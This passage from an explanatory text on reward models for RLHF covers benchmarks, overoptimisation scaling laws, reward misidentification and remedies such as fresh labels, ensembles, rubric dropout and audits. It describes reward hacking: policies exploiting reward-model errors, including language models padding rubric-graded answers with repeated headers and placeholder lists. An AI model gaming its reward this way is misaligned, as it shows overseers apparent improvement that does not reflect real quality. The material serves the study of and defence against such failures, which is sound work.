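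The experiment used one model, one training run and one set of weights, and the model started out barely better than guessing. The reward was also a hand-written formula, so the result is not evidence about how well learned rewards work, but it does offer a lesson in measurement. Sahoo and Shenk had designed a separate score to detect this kind of failure, but it depended almost entirely on response length. As the responses got longer, nearly all of them scored close to the maximum, so the score no longer helped distinguish right answers from wrong ones. The answer key did not have this problem, though researchers who use one should still report missing answers separately from wrong ones.

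Training directly on the automatic check doesn't always give the best result either. *SeekJudge* (2026) trained agents to use a computer, rewarding them with either a rule-based check or a learned judge. The agents trained on the rule-based check did best on the training tasks, but those trained on the judge succeeded 3.3 percentage points more often on test tasks (standard error 1.15 points). This is a reason to keep separate test tasks even when the check itself is the training reward.

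The larger limitation is that questions with answer keys are unlike the tasks that most need a learned reward. An AI judge can often recognise a correct mathematical answer by solving the problem itself. It can't judge the message about moving abroad this way, so its success on mathematics is weak evidence that it would be a good reward for that task.

### Fixed sets of comparisons

The test that needs the fewest resources does not involve a policy. Researchers collect pairs of responses in which one is known to be better, and measure how often the reward model prefers it. Ai2's *RewardBench*, released in 2024, was the first public benchmark of this kind for reward models. It had 2,985 prompts in four categories: chat, difficult chat, safety and reasoning. The *RewardBench* paper describes pairs in which the worse response has a subtle but verifiable fault, such as a bug in a program or an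 incorrect fact.

Developers soon reached scores as high as 95% on RewardBench, but some of that progress was misleading. According to *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026), the developers of one popular reward model had to remove 4,957 training pairs that overlapped with the benchmark's prompts. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found that, among the best reward models, those with higher RewardBench scores tended to produce worse policies when used for training.

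*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is a harder version of RewardBench with 1,865 prompts, about 70% of them unpublished questions from real users. In most categories, the reward model has to pick the one good response out of four, so random guessing scores 25%. A new category tests reward models on questions with several right answers. For the prompt "Name a color of the rainbow", a good reward model should score "red" and "green" about equally, and both well above any wrong answer.

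*Skywork-Reward-V2* gives scores on both versions for the same reward models.

| Reward model | RewardBench | RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|
| LDL-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 95.0 | 72.5 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | 93.7 | 78.2 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-1.7B | 90.3 | 68.3 |
| InternLM2-20B-Reward | 90.2 | 56.3 |

The last two were nearly tied on the first version but are 12 points apart on the second. The highest score Malik and colleagues report is 84.1, for a Skywork model with 8 billion parameters. That model scored only 66.3 on precise instructions, such as answering without the letter "u".

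By March 2026, RewardBench 2 was close to saturation, according to *IF-RewardBench* (2026), which offers a harder test of instruction-following. Among other successors, *Multimodal RewardBench 2* (Hu, Askari-Hemmat and colleagues, 2025) tests reward models on responses that mix text and images, and *OSReward* (2026) tests whether AI judges can tell if an agent completed a task on a computer. Claude Opus 4.8 was the most accurate of the 27 judges *OSReward* compares, followed by GPT-5.5. Researchers now tend to use several benchmarks together. *RM-OPD* (2026), for example, uses eight, including both versions of RewardBench.

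### Does a better score give a better policy?

Malik and colleagues tested 113 reward models by best-of-n selection. A language model wrote 16 responses to each question, and each reward model picked one. The average quality of the chosen responses, measured on seven standard tests, had a correlation of 0.87 with the reward model's RewardBench 2 score, so the score is a good predictor of how well a reward model works for best-of-n selection.

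They then used 17 of the reward models for reinforcement learning. Every run started from the same policy, an early version of Ai2's Tulu 3 model, which scored 54.1 on a set of nine tests.

| Reward models | RewardBench 2 | Best of 16 | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine built on Tulu, with similar training prompts | 49.8 to 68.7 | 48.0 to 53.8 | 59.5 to 60.7 |
| Three built on Tulu, made bad on purpose | 6.1 to 42.0 | 20.8 to 49.8 | 38.0 to 56.4 |
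| Two built on Tulu, with different training prompts | 65.6 to 66.7 | 49.2 to 50.0 | 57.0 to 58.5 |
| Three built on Llama Instruct | 69.4 to 72.9 | 54.7 to 56.4 | 54.5 to 56.4 |

The three reward models in the last row had the best benchmark scores and were the best at choosing responses, yet they barely improved the policy in training. Across all 17 reward models, these results give a correlation of about 0.72 between the benchmark score and the trained policy's score, but it falls to about −0.72 without the three models that the researchers deliberately spoiled by reversing preference labels.

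The negative figure mostly reflects the poor results of the mismatched reward models, so we shouldn't treat it as a general law. Among the nine well-matched reward models, the benchmark score made almost no difference. Malik and colleagues reported the best checkpoint from several settings for each reward model, and this may have concealed differences that would have appeared later in training.

Best-of-n selection resembles the benchmark much more closely than reinforcement learning does, because in both best-of-n selection and the benchmark, the reward model picks from a short list of responses that another model has already written. In reinforcement learning, the responses change as the policy trains. A reward model seems to work better under this change when it is built on the same base model as the policy and trained on similar prompts.

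A benchmark also checks only the order of the scores, while reinforcement learning depends on their sizes. *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes an 8-billion-parameter judge that was very accurate on a fixed test set. During training, it gave nearly the same reward to every response in a group, so the policy had little to learn from. A 1.7-billion-parameter judge spread its scores more widely and produced the best policy. The researchers examined only eight groups of four responses per judge, so the difference in spread is a plausible but not firmly established explanation for the result.

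The relationship also depends on the benchmark. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), which tests whether reward models can judge answers for a particular user, reports rank correlations of 0.26 with best-of-n results and 0.37 with reinforcement learning results. Two older benchmarks had lower correlations with both. All the reported correlations are odd multiples of 1/35, as rank correlations across only six reward models would be. With so few models, the differences between benchmarks could easily be due to chance.

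### An average that hides the important errors

High average accuracy can hide errors that training makes more common, as with the reward model that ignored vases. *CRITICHACK* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gives the clearest demonstration, using a simulated robot arm trained to open the middle drawer of a cabinet. The reward came from Robometer, a model that uses images of an attempt to estimate the probability that it succeeded. The simulator recorded which drawer actually opened.

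On the starting policy's attempts, a random success had an 85.0% chance of scoring higher than a random failure. But when the failure consisted of opening the upper drawer by mistake, the chance was only 53.9%, hardly better than a coin flip. Such mistakes made up about 17% of the failures. In the rest, the robot usually achieved little, and Robometer could easily tell them from successes:

$$0.17 \times 0.539 + 0.83 \times 0.914 \approx 0.850$$

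The table shows what happened to the policy, in percentages of all attempts. The last two rows give the changes in percentage points.

| | Opened the right drawer | Failed and opened the wrong drawer |
|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | 17.2 | 14.1 |
| Change after training on Robometer | +10.2 | +10.9 |
| Change after training on the simulator's record | +13.9 | +1.6 |

On a real robot, the policies trained on Robometer opened the wrong drawer in 24.2% of 120 trials, compared with 8.3% for the starting policy. Robometer's overall accuracy and the rising success rate, taken alone, would have suggested that the training had gone well.

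This follows from the formula for the best policy under a KL penalty, which multiplies the starting probabilities by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescales them. If $p_c$ is the share of attempts with outcome $c$, then under a strong penalty

$$\frac{d \ln p_c}{d(1/\beta)} \approx \bar r_c - \bar r$$

where $\bar r_c$ is the average reward for that outcome and $\bar r$ is the average for all attempts. An outcome becomes more common if its reward is above average, even if successes score higher still. Robometer's average reward was 0.64 for successes, 0.61 for wrong-drawer failures and 0.32 overall, so training increased both outcomes at the expense of attempts that achieved little.

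Researchers can calculate these averages before training. They run the starting policy, label each attempt by its outcome, score the attempts with the reward model and see whether any kind of failure scores above average. Luo and colleagues needed 120 to 512 attempts for this, compared with 5,040 for one training run. Their predictions were correct in all nine studies, and they made seven of the predictions before training.

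The main difficulty with this check is choosing the right average to compare failures with. When the robot had to stack one of two cubes, the policy was in effect choosing between them, so the researchers had to compare wrong stacks with correct stacks rather than with all attempts. The check also finds only the kinds of failure that someone thought to label.

Luo and colleagues note that earlier work had found the same condition for sycophancy in language models, which means agreeing with users even when they are wrong. A developer could sort a few hundred responses into correct answers, honest admissions of ignorance and invented facts, then compare the average reward of each group. If the invented facts score above average, training will probably produce more of them, even if the reward model scores well on RewardBench 2.

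### Choosing a substitute

A gold model is best for studying choices in the method, such as how many preference comparisons to collect or how strong to make the KL penalty. These studies take many runs, and comparing the runs can be informative even if the gold model scores some outputs oddly. Questions with known answers are better for testing whether a policy is exploiting the reward model's mistakes, because the answer key doesn't share them.

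Benchmarks are useful for choosing a reward model for best-of-n selection and for ruling out very bad ones. For reinforcement learning, Malik and colleagues recommend applying the training recipe of a high-scoring reward model to one's own base model, instead of using the finished reward model. A short training run with the intended policy is a better guide than a benchmark difference of a few points.

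None of these methods can show whether the woman moving abroad would find the trained model's advice more helpful, so researchers still have to ask people like her.

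## When the policy exploits errors in the reward model

The parcel robot can take two routes through the house. On the careful route, it goes around the shelves of vases, delivers three parcels and breaks nothing. On the reckless route, it cuts between the shelves, which leaves time for a fourth parcel but breaks five vases. While people were comparing clips, the robot never went near the shelves, so no clip showed a broken vase. The reward model learned to give a reward of 2 for each parcel and 0 for each broken vase.

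| Route | Parcels | Vases broken | Learned return | True return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 3 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Reckless | 4 | 5 | 8 | 3 |

The agent takes the reckless route because its learned return is higher. The reward model fitted every label correctly, and its error did no harm until the agent learned to exploit it.

The policy can take a while to find an error in the reward model. If the robot starts out delivering one parcel per run, the learned and true returns both begin at 2, and both rise to 6 as it masters the careful route. Then it finds the gap between the shelves, and the learned return rises to 8 while the true return falls to 3. *Overoptimisation* is training past this point. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) defines the regime that follows as one where raising the proxy reward strictly lowers the true reward. People use *reward hacking* more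 loosely, for any exploitation of a flawed reward, including cases where the true reward merely stops improving.

An imperfect reward model doesn't have to produce this rise and fall. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, gives the example of a proxy that is too high by the same amount everywhere and so still ranks every response correctly. With other errors, the true reward may fall from the start, or fall and then recover. The outcome depends on whether the errors favour behaviour the policy can reach.

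### Games with a frozen reward model

The endless Pong rallies in Christiano and colleagues' 2017 experiments appeared when the researchers collected all the labels at the start of training. As the agent improved, it reached situations those labels didn't cover, and the researchers concluded that people need to give feedback throughout training.

Ibarz and colleagues tested this more directly a year later. They took the reward model from the most successful run of each Atari game, froze it, and trained a new agent on it from scratch. Although the new agent had a finished reward model from its first step, it did not do significantly better in any game than agents whose reward model had kept learning. It did much worse in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, where the return measured by the reward model kept rising while the game score collapsed.

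These reward models had already guided one agent to a good score, so they were adequate for the behaviour that agent had shown. The new agent could behave in other ways, and nobody was labelling that behaviour. The researchers attribute some of the loopholes to timing, because the learned rewards matched the true ones less closely over short periods than over long ones. A parcel robot could exploit the same kind of error if its reward model gave the 2 points for a delivery when the robot reached the customer's door, a second before it delivered the parcel. The total would be right over a normal run, but the robot could also keep backing away from the door and walking up again, collecting 2 points each time.

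Ibarz and colleagues found persistent reward hacking only when they froze the reward model. While the model was still receiving new labels, the score sometimes dropped as the learned reward rose, especially when the labels contained mistakes, but it then recovered.

### Measuring how hard a policy has optimised

Researchers studying overoptimisation in language models commonly measure how much optimisation has taken place by the KL divergence between the trained policy and the starting policy. For best-of-n selection, they can calculate this divergence from n alone.

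Rank all the responses that the starting policy might give to a prompt, and let $u$ be the fraction that score lower than a given response. For a single random response, $u$ is spread evenly between 0 and 1. For the best of $n$ responses, its density is $nu^{n-1}$, which is also the ratio of the new probability to the old one. The KL divergence is the average logarithm of this ratio. Since $\ln u$ averages $-1/n$ for the best of $n$,

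$$D_{\text{KL}} = \ln n + (n-1)\left(-\frac{1}{n}\right) = \ln n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

This assumes that no two responses tie. In general the formula gives an upper limit.

| Responses per prompt | 1 | 4 | 16 | 64 | 1,000 | 60,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL divergence | 0 | 0.64 | 1.84 | 3.17 | 5.91 | 10.00 |

The divergence grows very slowly with $n$, and best-of-n selection can't make any response more than $n$ times as likely as before. A response that exploits the reward model but turns up once in a million attempts will remain rare with $n = 64$. Reinforcement learning has no such limit, because each update starts from the policy that the last one produced.

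### How the gold score rises and falls

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) ran the standard experiment in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the gold model and had it label 100,000 pairs of responses. They trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on these labels, holding back a tenth of them for testing. Then they optimised a language model with 1.2 billion parameters against each proxy, by best-of-n selection or by reinforcement learning. They set the KL penalty to zero in all but one experiment, and shifted the scores so that the starting policy's average score was 0.

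The gold score rose at first and later fell. With $d = \sqrt{D_{\text{KL}}}$, two formulas fitted the curves well:

$$R_{\text{best-of-n}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d) \qquad\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \ln d)$$

Here $\alpha$ sets how fast the gold score rises at first and $\beta$ how strongly overoptimisation pulls it down. Each method has its own values of both. (This $\beta$ is unrelated to the strength of the KL penalty.) The researchers found the formulas by trial and error. The one for reinforcement learning probably fails very close to the start, where its slope is infinite. But they chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results only up to $n = 1{,}000$, and it correctly predicted results up to $n = 60{,}000$.

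Some invented values show how the best-of-n formula behaves. If $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.25$, the gold score changes like this:

| Responses per prompt (about) | 6 | 150 | 22,000 | 24 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL divergence | 1 | 4 | 9 | 16 |
| Gold score | 0.75 | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0 |

With these values, nobody would do much harm by picking the best of a few hundred responses. We can find the peak of either curve by setting its slope to zero:

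| Method | Distance $d$ at the peak | Gold score at the peak | Distance $d$ at which the whole gain is gone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-n | $\alpha/2\beta$ | $\alpha^2/4\beta$ | $\alpha/\beta$ |
| Reinforcement learning | $e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$ | $\beta e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$ | $e^{\alpha/\beta}$ |

Larger proxy reward models led to higher gold scores. In reinforcement learning, $\alpha$ was nearly the same across reward model sizes, while $\beta$ fell smoothly as size increased. If $\alpha = 1$ and a larger model lowers $\beta$ from 0.5 to 0.4, the peak gold score rises from 1.36 to 1.79, and the distance at which it occurs increases from 2.7 to 4.5. The researchers could use these trends to predict the peak gold score for a reward model of a given size.

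More labels also helped, though less regularly, and Gao and colleagues found no formula for the effect. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Using four times as many labels gave a substantial improvement, but training four times on the same labels instead of once made no difference. The researchers found weak evidence that reward models with equal loss on held-out comparisons withstand optimisation equally well, whether a low loss comes from more parameters or more data.

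A policy with 6 billion parameters exploited the reward model's errors about as much as a smaller one. Its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between its proxy and gold scores was about the same. The larger policy started with a higher gold score and gained less from training. Gao and colleagues compared only these two sizes, and they warn that their trends may not hold for models capable of deliberately manipulating a reward model.

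They also found that KL divergence is a poor way to compare methods. Reinforcement learning needed a much larger KL divergence than best-of-n selection to produce the same improvement or the same amount of overoptimisation. A policy can move a long way from its starting point in directions that don't affect the reward. When the researchers plotted the gold score against the proxy score instead, the two methods looked much more alike, and reinforcement learning reached a higher peak.

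### Why the gold score falls

Random error in the reward model can't explain the fall by itself. Let the proxy reward be the gold reward $X$ plus independent noise $Z$, both normally distributed. Among responses with a given proxy reward, the expected gold reward increases with the proxy reward at the rate

$$\frac{\text{Var}(X)}{\text{Var}(X) + \text{Var}(Z)}$$

If the noise varies as much as the gold reward, raising the proxy reward by 2 raises the gold reward by 1 on average. The other half of the increase is noise, but the average gold reward never goes down. Gao and colleagues think this kind of error explains why the gold reward rises more slowly than the proxy reward early in their curves.

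They attribute the fall to responses unlike any in the reward model's training data. For example, longer answers may usually be better among ordinary responses, so the reward model scores length highly. Training then produces answers longer than any that people compared, at which point adding text no longer helps. Wang and colleagues give much the same explanation in their survey of reward hacking.

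Training without a separate reward model doesn't avoid the problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) examines DPO and similar methods, using GPT-4's judgements in place of a gold score. The formula for reinforcement learning also fitted these results, with half the error of a quadratic curve in the KL divergence. A quadratic curve in $d$ fitted about as well as that formula, so the results don't single out one of them. Correcting the objective for length did not stop the overoptimisation and may have made it worse.

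### The same pattern in 2026

Many developers now give an AI judge a written list of criteria, called a *rubric*, for each prompt. The reward is the weighted share of the criteria that the response meets:

$$R = \frac{\sum_k w_k s_k}{\sum_k w_k}$$

where $w_k$ is the weight of a criterion and $s_k$ is 1 if the judge considers it met and 0 if not. A rubric seems harder to exploit than a single unexplained score, because anybody can read what it rewards.

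In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on medical rubrics, using GPT-4o mini as a cheap judge. Every 20 steps, they tested the model on a separate set of medical questions with rubrics written by physicians. Both the training judge and a stronger one, Claude Sonnet 4.6, graded these answers. The stronger judge cost 20 times as much, so it could not grade every answer during training.

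The stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and had fallen by step 600, while the training judge's score kept rising to 72%. The fall was steeper on science questions, from 67.5% near step 200 to about 46% at step 600.

Any constant bias in the stronger judge couldn't make one curve fall while the other rises, but a bias that changes as the policy changes could. Yang and colleagues therefore also looked at the responses. Late ones consisted largely of repeated headers and placeholder lists, which met the criteria about structure but added little content. Every late science response also reached the length limit, so some of the fall may come from answers that were cut off.

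The rent-seeking study by Wang and colleagues found a milder result. In economics, a firm seeks rent when it gains from a regulator without producing anything of value. In the study, the policy corresponds to the firm and the proxy reward model to the regulator. In one run, the unconfirmed share of the proxy gain rose from 7% at step 50 to 39% at step 600. The gold score in that run peaked at step 370 and then stayed flat, so almost none of the later gain in proxy reward reflected real improvement. The table gives the average share at the end of training for each combination of policy and proxy.

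| Policy | Proxy reward model | Unconfirmed share of the proxy gain |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen | Qwen | 41% |
| Qwen | Llama | 43% |
| Llama | Qwen | 61% |
| Llama | Llama | 66% |

The share depended much more on the policy than on the reward model. Wang and colleagues suggest that the weaker Llama policy had less real quality to gain from training. They found no sign that a policy exploits a reward model more easily when both are built on the same base model. Reward models scored responses from their own family about 0.1 standard deviations higher, but this advantage existed before training and didn't grow. Malik and colleagues' advice to build the reward model on the policy's own base model therefore seems safe in this respect.

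### Fresh labels

New labels on the policy's current behaviour are the most direct remedy. A labeller who compares the parcel robot's two routes will prefer the careful one, although the reward model scores it 6 against 8 for the other. The model gives that choice a probability of only $\sigma(-2) = 0.119$, so the correction is large. With the same step size of 0.1 as before, the weights change as follows:

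$$(2, 0) + 0.1 \times 0.881 \times (3 - 4,\; 0 - 5) \approx (1.91, -0.44)$$

The careful route now scores 5.74 and the reckless one 5.45. A single comparison reversed the order because it included something absent from the reward model's earlier training data.

Gao and colleagues used their formula to estimate how much repeated rounds of labelling would help. They assumed that $\alpha$ and $\beta$ stay the same in every round and that the distances add up. If $k$ rounds each cover a distance of $d/k$, the final gold score is

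$$k \times \frac{d}{k}\left(\alpha - \beta \ln \frac{d}{k}\right) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \ln d + \beta \ln k)$$

Using $k$ rounds adds $\beta d \ln k$ to the gold score. With $\alpha = 1$, $\beta = 0.4$ and $d = 6$, one round gives a score of 1.70, a second adds 1.66 and a third adds 0.97. These figures are calculated rather than experimental, and the formula must fail for large $k$ because labelling cannot raise the score without limit. But a 2025 study of repeated rounds, which Wang and colleagues cite in their rent-seeking paper, also found that further rounds reduced overoptimisation, with diminishing gains.

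Together with the Atari results, this makes a good case for collecting labels throughout training. This works only if the labeller can see the fault in time. A developer who buys labels in weekly batches may finish a training run before the first useful comparison arrives.

### The KL penalty

Gao and colleagues varied the strength of the KL penalty and found that, at a given KL divergence, the penalty raised the proxy score but not the gold score. It slowed the policy down and made it settle earlier, which had the same effect as stopping training early. They caution that this result may depend heavily on their training settings, and the algorithm they used already limits how far each update can move the policy.

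Stopping early can still be worthwhile. Wang and colleagues think the gold score levelled off in their rent-seeking experiments, instead of falling, because of the KL penalty. With a very weak penalty of 0.001, the gold score fell 0.067 standard deviations from its peak, compared with at most 0.007 for penalties of 0.01 and 0.05. However, even a fall of 0.067 is small, and the runs with the two stronger penalties used only one random seed each.

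The penalty has a deeper weakness if some errors in the reward model are enormous. Take a kind of response that is very rare under the starting policy and that the reward model overrates by $M$. If the policy raises its probability from $q$ to 1%, the average proxy reward goes up by about $0.01M$, and the KL divergence becomes

$$0.01 \ln\frac{0.01}{q} + 0.99 \ln\frac{0.99}{1-q}$$

The penalty grows only with the logarithm of how rare the response is. Whether the move is worthwhile depends on how quickly large errors become rare. The table compares normally distributed errors, with a standard deviation of 1, to *heavy-tailed* errors, for which the chance of an error above $M$ is $1/M^2$.

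| Rarity of the response | KL divergence | Proxy gain, normal errors | Proxy gain, heavy-tailed errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in a million | 0.08 | 0.05 | 10 |
| 1 in a trillion | 0.22 | 0.07 | 10,000 |

When the reward model's errors are normally distributed, the policy gains little from rare responses with overestimated rewards, and real improvements raise the proxy reward more for the same divergence. When the errors are heavy-tailed, the policy can gain almost any amount of proxy reward for a tiny penalty by producing such responses 1% of the time, and the other 99% of its responses need not improve at all. Making the penalty ten or a hundred times stronger doesn't help, because the policy can exploit even rarer errors.

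The argument concerns the best possible policy under the penalty, but training may never find a response that turns up once in a trillion attempts. In the experiments of Gao and colleagues, the gold score rose substantially before it fell, so training evidently didn't find such extreme errors first. Capping the reward removes this problem because it limits how large an error can be. Best-of-n selection mostly avoids it too, because it can't raise the probability of a rare response by much.

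### Ensembles of reward models

One reward model may overrate a response that another does not, so several models' scores can be combined by voting, or the policy can be given the lowest score. *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (Wang, Liu and Koike-Akino, 2026) shows with a simple calculation that how much this helps depends on whether the models make the same mistakes.

A question has one right and one wrong answer. Each of $m$ reward models scores the right answer higher by 1 on average, with a standard deviation of $\sigma_0$ across questions, and the correlation between any two models is $\eta$. If all these quantities are normally distributed, the average of the models picks the right answer with probability

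$$\Phi\left(\sqrt{\frac{m}{\sigma_0^2\,(1 + \eta(m-1))}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. With $\sigma_0 = 1$, this gives:

| Correlation between models | One model | Five models | Very many models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 84% | 99% | 100% |
| 0.5 | 84% | 90% | 92% |

A group of independent models soon becomes almost perfect as it grows, but with a correlation of 0.5, the group never gets beyond 92%, however many models it has. Reward models trained on the same labels or built on the same base model probably have a lot in common. Earlier work cited by the rent-seeking paper found that ensembles reduce reward hacking but don't eliminate it, and that members with shared pretraining make correlated errors.

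The rent-seeking experiments are less encouraging. Wang and colleagues trained a policy on the lower of two scores, one from a Qwen reward model and one from a Llama model. AI judges preferred its responses to the starting policy's 61.4% of the time, compared with 66.6% for a policy trained on the Qwen model alone. Responses grew to an average of 728 tokens. Both reward models had learned from the same comparisons, which may be why the second was a poor check on the first. Two models are also a very small ensemble. A length penalty kept responses short, but the judges preferred them slightly less often, at 60.4%.

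### Rubric dropout and early stopping

Yang and colleagues tried to make their rubrics harder to exploit by randomly removing 30% or 50% of the criteria at each training step, always keeping at least three. They scored all 16 responses to a prompt on the same remaining criteria, so the scores stayed comparable.

Randomly removing criteria doesn't change which responses score best on average, but it makes some rewards less reliable than others. Consider two answers that both lead a third by 4 points, one because of a single criterion with a weight of 4 and the other because of four criteria with a weight of 1 each. If each criterion has a 50% chance of removal, both leads average 2 before rescaling, but the standard deviation is 2 for the lead from one criterion and 1 for the lead from four. A trick that satisfies one criterion therefore gets a noisier reward than a broadly better answer.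 Yang and colleagues offer this as an intuition for why the method might work, and don't claim to have established it.

The table gives the stronger judge's scores for the 8-billion-parameter model, in percent.

| Questions | Criteria removed | Best checkpoint | Average over steps 400 to 600 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | None | 31.2 | 28.2 |
| Medical | 50% | 31.5 | 30.1 |
| Science | None | 67.5 | 50.4 |
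| Science | 50% | 69.8 | 57.4 |

Dropout reduced the decline but did not prevent it. The science score fell 16.4 points from its peak with dropout, compared with 21.5 without it. The benefit was less consistent for smaller models, and removing 60% of the medical criteria did slightly worse than removing none. Each condition was run only once. Removing near-duplicate criteria together worked better than removing them separately, because separate removal often leaves at least one duplicate in place, and the policy is still rewarded for the same exploit. If three criteria measure the same thing and each has a 50% chance of removal, all three are removed only one time in eight.

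The results in the table also strongly support early stopping. The best checkpoint from ordinary training on science questions scored 67.5, ten points above the late average with dropout. However, it is hard to know when to stop, because the proxy reward is still rising at that point. Yang and colleagues could consult a stronger judge every 20 steps. A developer with only human labellers would have to ask them to compare responses from many checkpoints. With 100 comparisons, the win rate has a standard error of about 5 percentage points, which is small enough to detect a collapse like the one in science but could easily hide a slow decline.

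### Audits

Instead of checking the policy only between training steps, a developer can let some of the checks affect its reward. In the rent-seeking study, Wang and colleagues audited a random fraction $p$ of the responses during training. A response that escaped the audit received its proxy reward. An audited response received

$$r_{\text{gold}} - F \times \max(0,\; r_{\text{proxy}} - r_{\text{gold}} - \tau)$$

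so it got the gold reward, minus a fine if the proxy had overrated it by more than a tolerance $\tau$. They set $\tau$ so that only the most overrated tenth of the starting policy's responses would exceed it.

A classic theory in the economics of crime predicts that a small chance of a heavy fine deters as well as a large chance of a light one if the expected fine is the same. Wang and colleagues tested this by keeping the expected fine, $p \times F$, equal to 1. The table shows how often AI judges preferred the trained policy's responses to the starting policy's.

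| Share of responses audited | Fine $F$ | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 66.6% |
| 2% | 50 | 67.2% |
| 5% | None | 68.0% |
| 5% | 20 | 70.8% |
| 20% | 5 | 71.4% |
| The most suspicious, about 5% at first | 20 | 73.1% |

Frequent, mild audits worked better than rare, severe ones. Wang and colleagues think this is partly because a rare but very large penalty lets a few responses dominate an update. The rare audits cut the unconfirmed share of the proxy gain from 41% to 20%, but the judges hardly noticed a difference. Audits train the policy on the gold score, so a better gold score is weak evidence that the responses improved. The researchers were right to rely on separate judges for the main comparison.

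In the last row, the audits targeted responses that the Qwen reward model scored much higher than the Llama model did. This method had the highest win rate, but its lead over random audits at 5% could be due to chance. As the policy changed, the two reward models disagreed more often, and the share of audited responses gradually rose to 8.2%. Slightly more responses than expected fell just below the threshold for an audit, much as taxpayers' incomes cluster just below a higher tax band. Random audits have no threshold to stay below, but the difference between the two methods in this excess was not statistically significant.

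All these audits used a gold model, which costs little to run. Each training run produced 307,200 responses, so a 5% audit checks 15,360 of them and a 20% audit checks 61,440. At a dollar per check, the low end of Lambert's estimate for human preferences, having people do the checks would cost about \$15,000 or \$61,000 per run. They would also have to score each response on the same scale as the proxy reward, which people find hard to do consistently.

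## When the reward model learns the wrong features

Audits can catch a policy that exploits an error in the reward model, but the reward model may have had that error from the start, even if it predicts its labels almost perfectly. Suppose the parcel robot has to stop at a customer's door, 10 metres along a hall, and its true reward at position $x$ is $-|x - 10|$. In every labelled clip, the robot stops short of the door. A reward model that outputs $x$ ranks all these clips correctly.

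| Where the robot stops | True reward | Learned reward |
|---|---|---|
| 2 metres | −8 | 2 |
| 6 metres | −4 | 6 |
| 9 metres | −1 | 9 |
| 30 metres | −20 | 30 |

Up to the door, the learned reward is 10 more than the true one, and comparing clips of equal length can't reveal a constant difference. Beyond the door, the true reward falls while the learned one keeps rising, so the trained robot drives past the customer. More clips of the same kind wouldn't help, because they would fit both rewards. Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, call this *reward misidentification*. The reward model predicts held-out comparisons well, but an agent trained on it scores poorly on the true reward.

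### Accurate reward models, bad agents

Tien and colleagues studied the problem in three simulated tasks with known rewards. In one, an arm with two joints had to bring its tip to a target. In another, a robot had to feed a patient with a spoon, and in the third, a robot had to scratch an itch on a person's arm. The researchers trained an expert on the true reward, then replaced anywhere from none to all of its actions with random ones, so that its runs ranged from excellent to very poor. They paired 324 of these runs in every possible way, which gave 52,326 comparisons, and labelled them without error. The reward model's inputs included everything that the true reward depended on.

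| | Reaching | Feeding | Scratching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test comparisons predicted correctly | 96.6% | 97.6% | 92.8% |
| Learned return of the agent trained on the learned reward | 45.0 | 277.2 | 16.6 |
| Learned return of the agent trained on the true reward | 3.4 | 124.0 | 10.3 |
| Success rate of the agent trained on the learned reward | 10% | 60% | 1% |
| Success rate of the agent trained on the true reward | 83% | 99% | 97% |

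In every task, the agent trained on the learned reward collected more of that reward than the successful agent did, so the reinforcement learning algorithm did not cause the failures.

The feeding robot made the same mistake as the imaginary parcel robot. Most runs approached the mouth from the front, so the reward model learned to reward movement in that direction, and the robot carried the spoon towards the back of the patient's head. The two-jointed arm folded up and spun, even though the reward model had correctly scored a folded arm below one that reached the target in the test comparisons. Faster joint movement was associated with slightly higher rewards in the training data, and the arm spun so fast that this effect added up to a large reward.

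Using more comparisons did not reliably fix the problem. Increasing the number from 780 to 52,326 raised the success rate at feeding from 6% to 60%, but the success rate at scratching stayed near zero. In the reaching task, the success rate rose from 4% to 10% while the true return fell from −13 to −43.

On the cheetah robot, by contrast, misidentification largely disappeared with 7,140 comparisons. Tien and colleagues attribute this to the task's simple reward, which depends almost entirely on forward speed, a number the reward model receives directly. A method that passes a test on the cheetah could therefore still misidentify a more complicated reward.

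### Irrelevant inputs, wrong labels and hidden information

The researchers then varied one condition at a time. Removing inputs that didn't affect the true reward, such as joint speeds, greatly improved the reaching agent. It didn't help with feeding, because the misleading input there was the spoon's position relative to the mouth, which does affect the true reward.

Noisy labellers like those in B-Pref made the agents much worse, although the reward models' test accuracy stayed high. This happened even in an experiment where the labeller was wrong in fewer than 3% of comparisons. A reward model with 99.5% accuracy on held-out data could train a worse agent than one with 98.5%.

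The EPIC distance could mislead in the same way. Tien and colleagues used it to measure how far two learned rewards for the feeding task were from the true reward, first on the kind of runs used to fit them and then on the behaviour of the trained agents.

| Labels | Distance on the reward model's training behaviour | Distance on the trained agents' behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Without errors | 0.165 | 0.130 |
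| Noisy | 0.136 | 0.164 |

On familiar behaviour, the reward learned from noisy labels looked closer to the truth.

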